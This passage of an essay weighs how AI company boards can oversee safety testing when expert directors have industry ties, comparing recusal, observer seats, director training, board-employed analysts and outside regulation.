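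An expert with ties to the industry may still report more problems than an independent generalist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expert would notice 80% of badly run tests and the generalist 20%. If the ties kept the expert quiet about half of the problems they noticed, the board would still hear about 40% of the badly run tests. The ties would have to suppress three-quarters of the expert's warnings before the generalist did as well. But this calculation leaves out the other directors, who may stop asking questions once the expert looks satisfied, and a compromised expert could then be worse than no expert.

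Nell Minow and Charles Elson, two corporate governance specialists, told Meyer that directors with stakes in competing AI companies should choose one side. Minow doubted that recusal could help, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". Her argument is strong for a company that does little except build AI. But she and Elson were discussing investors like Hoffman and Andreessen, and their argument is stronger against Kolter, who has a current business interest, than against Christiano, who held roles at AI companies in the past.

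Anthropic's board fits the third view, that generalists with good advisers are enough. The National Association of Corporate Directors takes a similar position on cybersecurity. Advisers come from the same small pool as expert directors, so they have the same ties. But a board can hire two advisers with opposite ties, perhaps one who used to work at OpenAI and one whose research Anthropic's backers fund, and give weight to their agreement. If the two disagree, a board of generalists may have to side with the more confident speaker.

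Toner and McCauley think no board is enough without outside regulation. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they write that they joined OpenAI's board cautiously optimistic that its structure could be a model for other developers, but that their experience changed their minds. The case for regulation doesn't depend on how well they handled the firing. Regulators don't lose their jobs when a company's employees threaten to leave, and their agency can forbid them to own shares in the companies they inspect. Regulation also makes better use of scarce experts, because one team of 20 could examine every developer's models, while each director would see only one company's.

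Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after it fired Sam Altman in 2023, rejected former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's account of events. They cited an outside law firm's review, which found that product safety concerns had not caused the firing. That is a fair reply about 2023, but it doesn't address whether a board can resist commercial pressure.

A harder problem for Toner and McCauley is that a regulator must recruit from the same pool and may lose its experts to the companies. Christiano's appointment is an example, and Financial News reports suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence policy. An official who hopes for a board seat might also go easy on a likely employer. Toner and McCauley's view also offers little guidance to directors who must soon vote on a release under existing rules.

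### What each remedy costs

Recusal is the usual remedy. Douglas Chia, a governance scholar at Rutgers, told Meyer that a recused director leaves the room and doesn't vote, but may still know confidential information about both companies. On a safety committee, recusal can also remove the expert when the other members most need one. If Kolter stepped aside whenever Gray Swan's tests were part of the evidence, Christiano would probably need the votes of two of the SSC's three other members to order a delay, instead of one. A better rule would let an expert with a conflict of interest explain the evidence and answer questions before leaving for the vote.

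An observer seat has a similar effect, since the expert can still advise the board but has no vote. It would have suited Hoffman quite well, because OpenAI mainly needed his experience, but it would not have addressed the worry over Zilis, because observers hear the same discussions as directors.

Even academics and former officials can have ties to the industry. Kolter is a professor with a company, and Cuéllar was a former judge who took a job at Anthropic. A longer break from the industry would weaken such ties but leave experts with out-of-date knowledge. An evaluator who stopped work in September 2024 and joined a board two years later would have missed nearly everything developers have learned about testing models that reason at length.

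Training generalist directors creates no new ties if the teachers come from outside the company. It takes a few days of the directors' time and would help them ask basic questions about a test, though probably not the follow-up questions. It could also do harm if a director left a two-day course believing it had prepared them to ask those too.

The most promising remedy is probably to hire technical staff who work only for the board. Outside directors serve part-time, so most active experts must also earn a living elsewhere, and those who know frontier models usually do so in AI. A full-time analyst can give up other employers, clients and grants. The pool of candidates would also be much larger, because the board could hire good evaluators who have no management experience.

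One reader of Christiano's statement asked whether OpenAI's nonprofit board could employ its own safety researchers. It probably could, under OpenAI's agreement with California. The researchers would still depend on the company for access to models, and after a few years away from a developer they would know less about how it trains its models. They would not be entirely independent of the company's finances either, since the nonprofit owns a significant stake in it. The board would at least have to pay them in cash, because shares would give them the financial tie it was trying to avoid.
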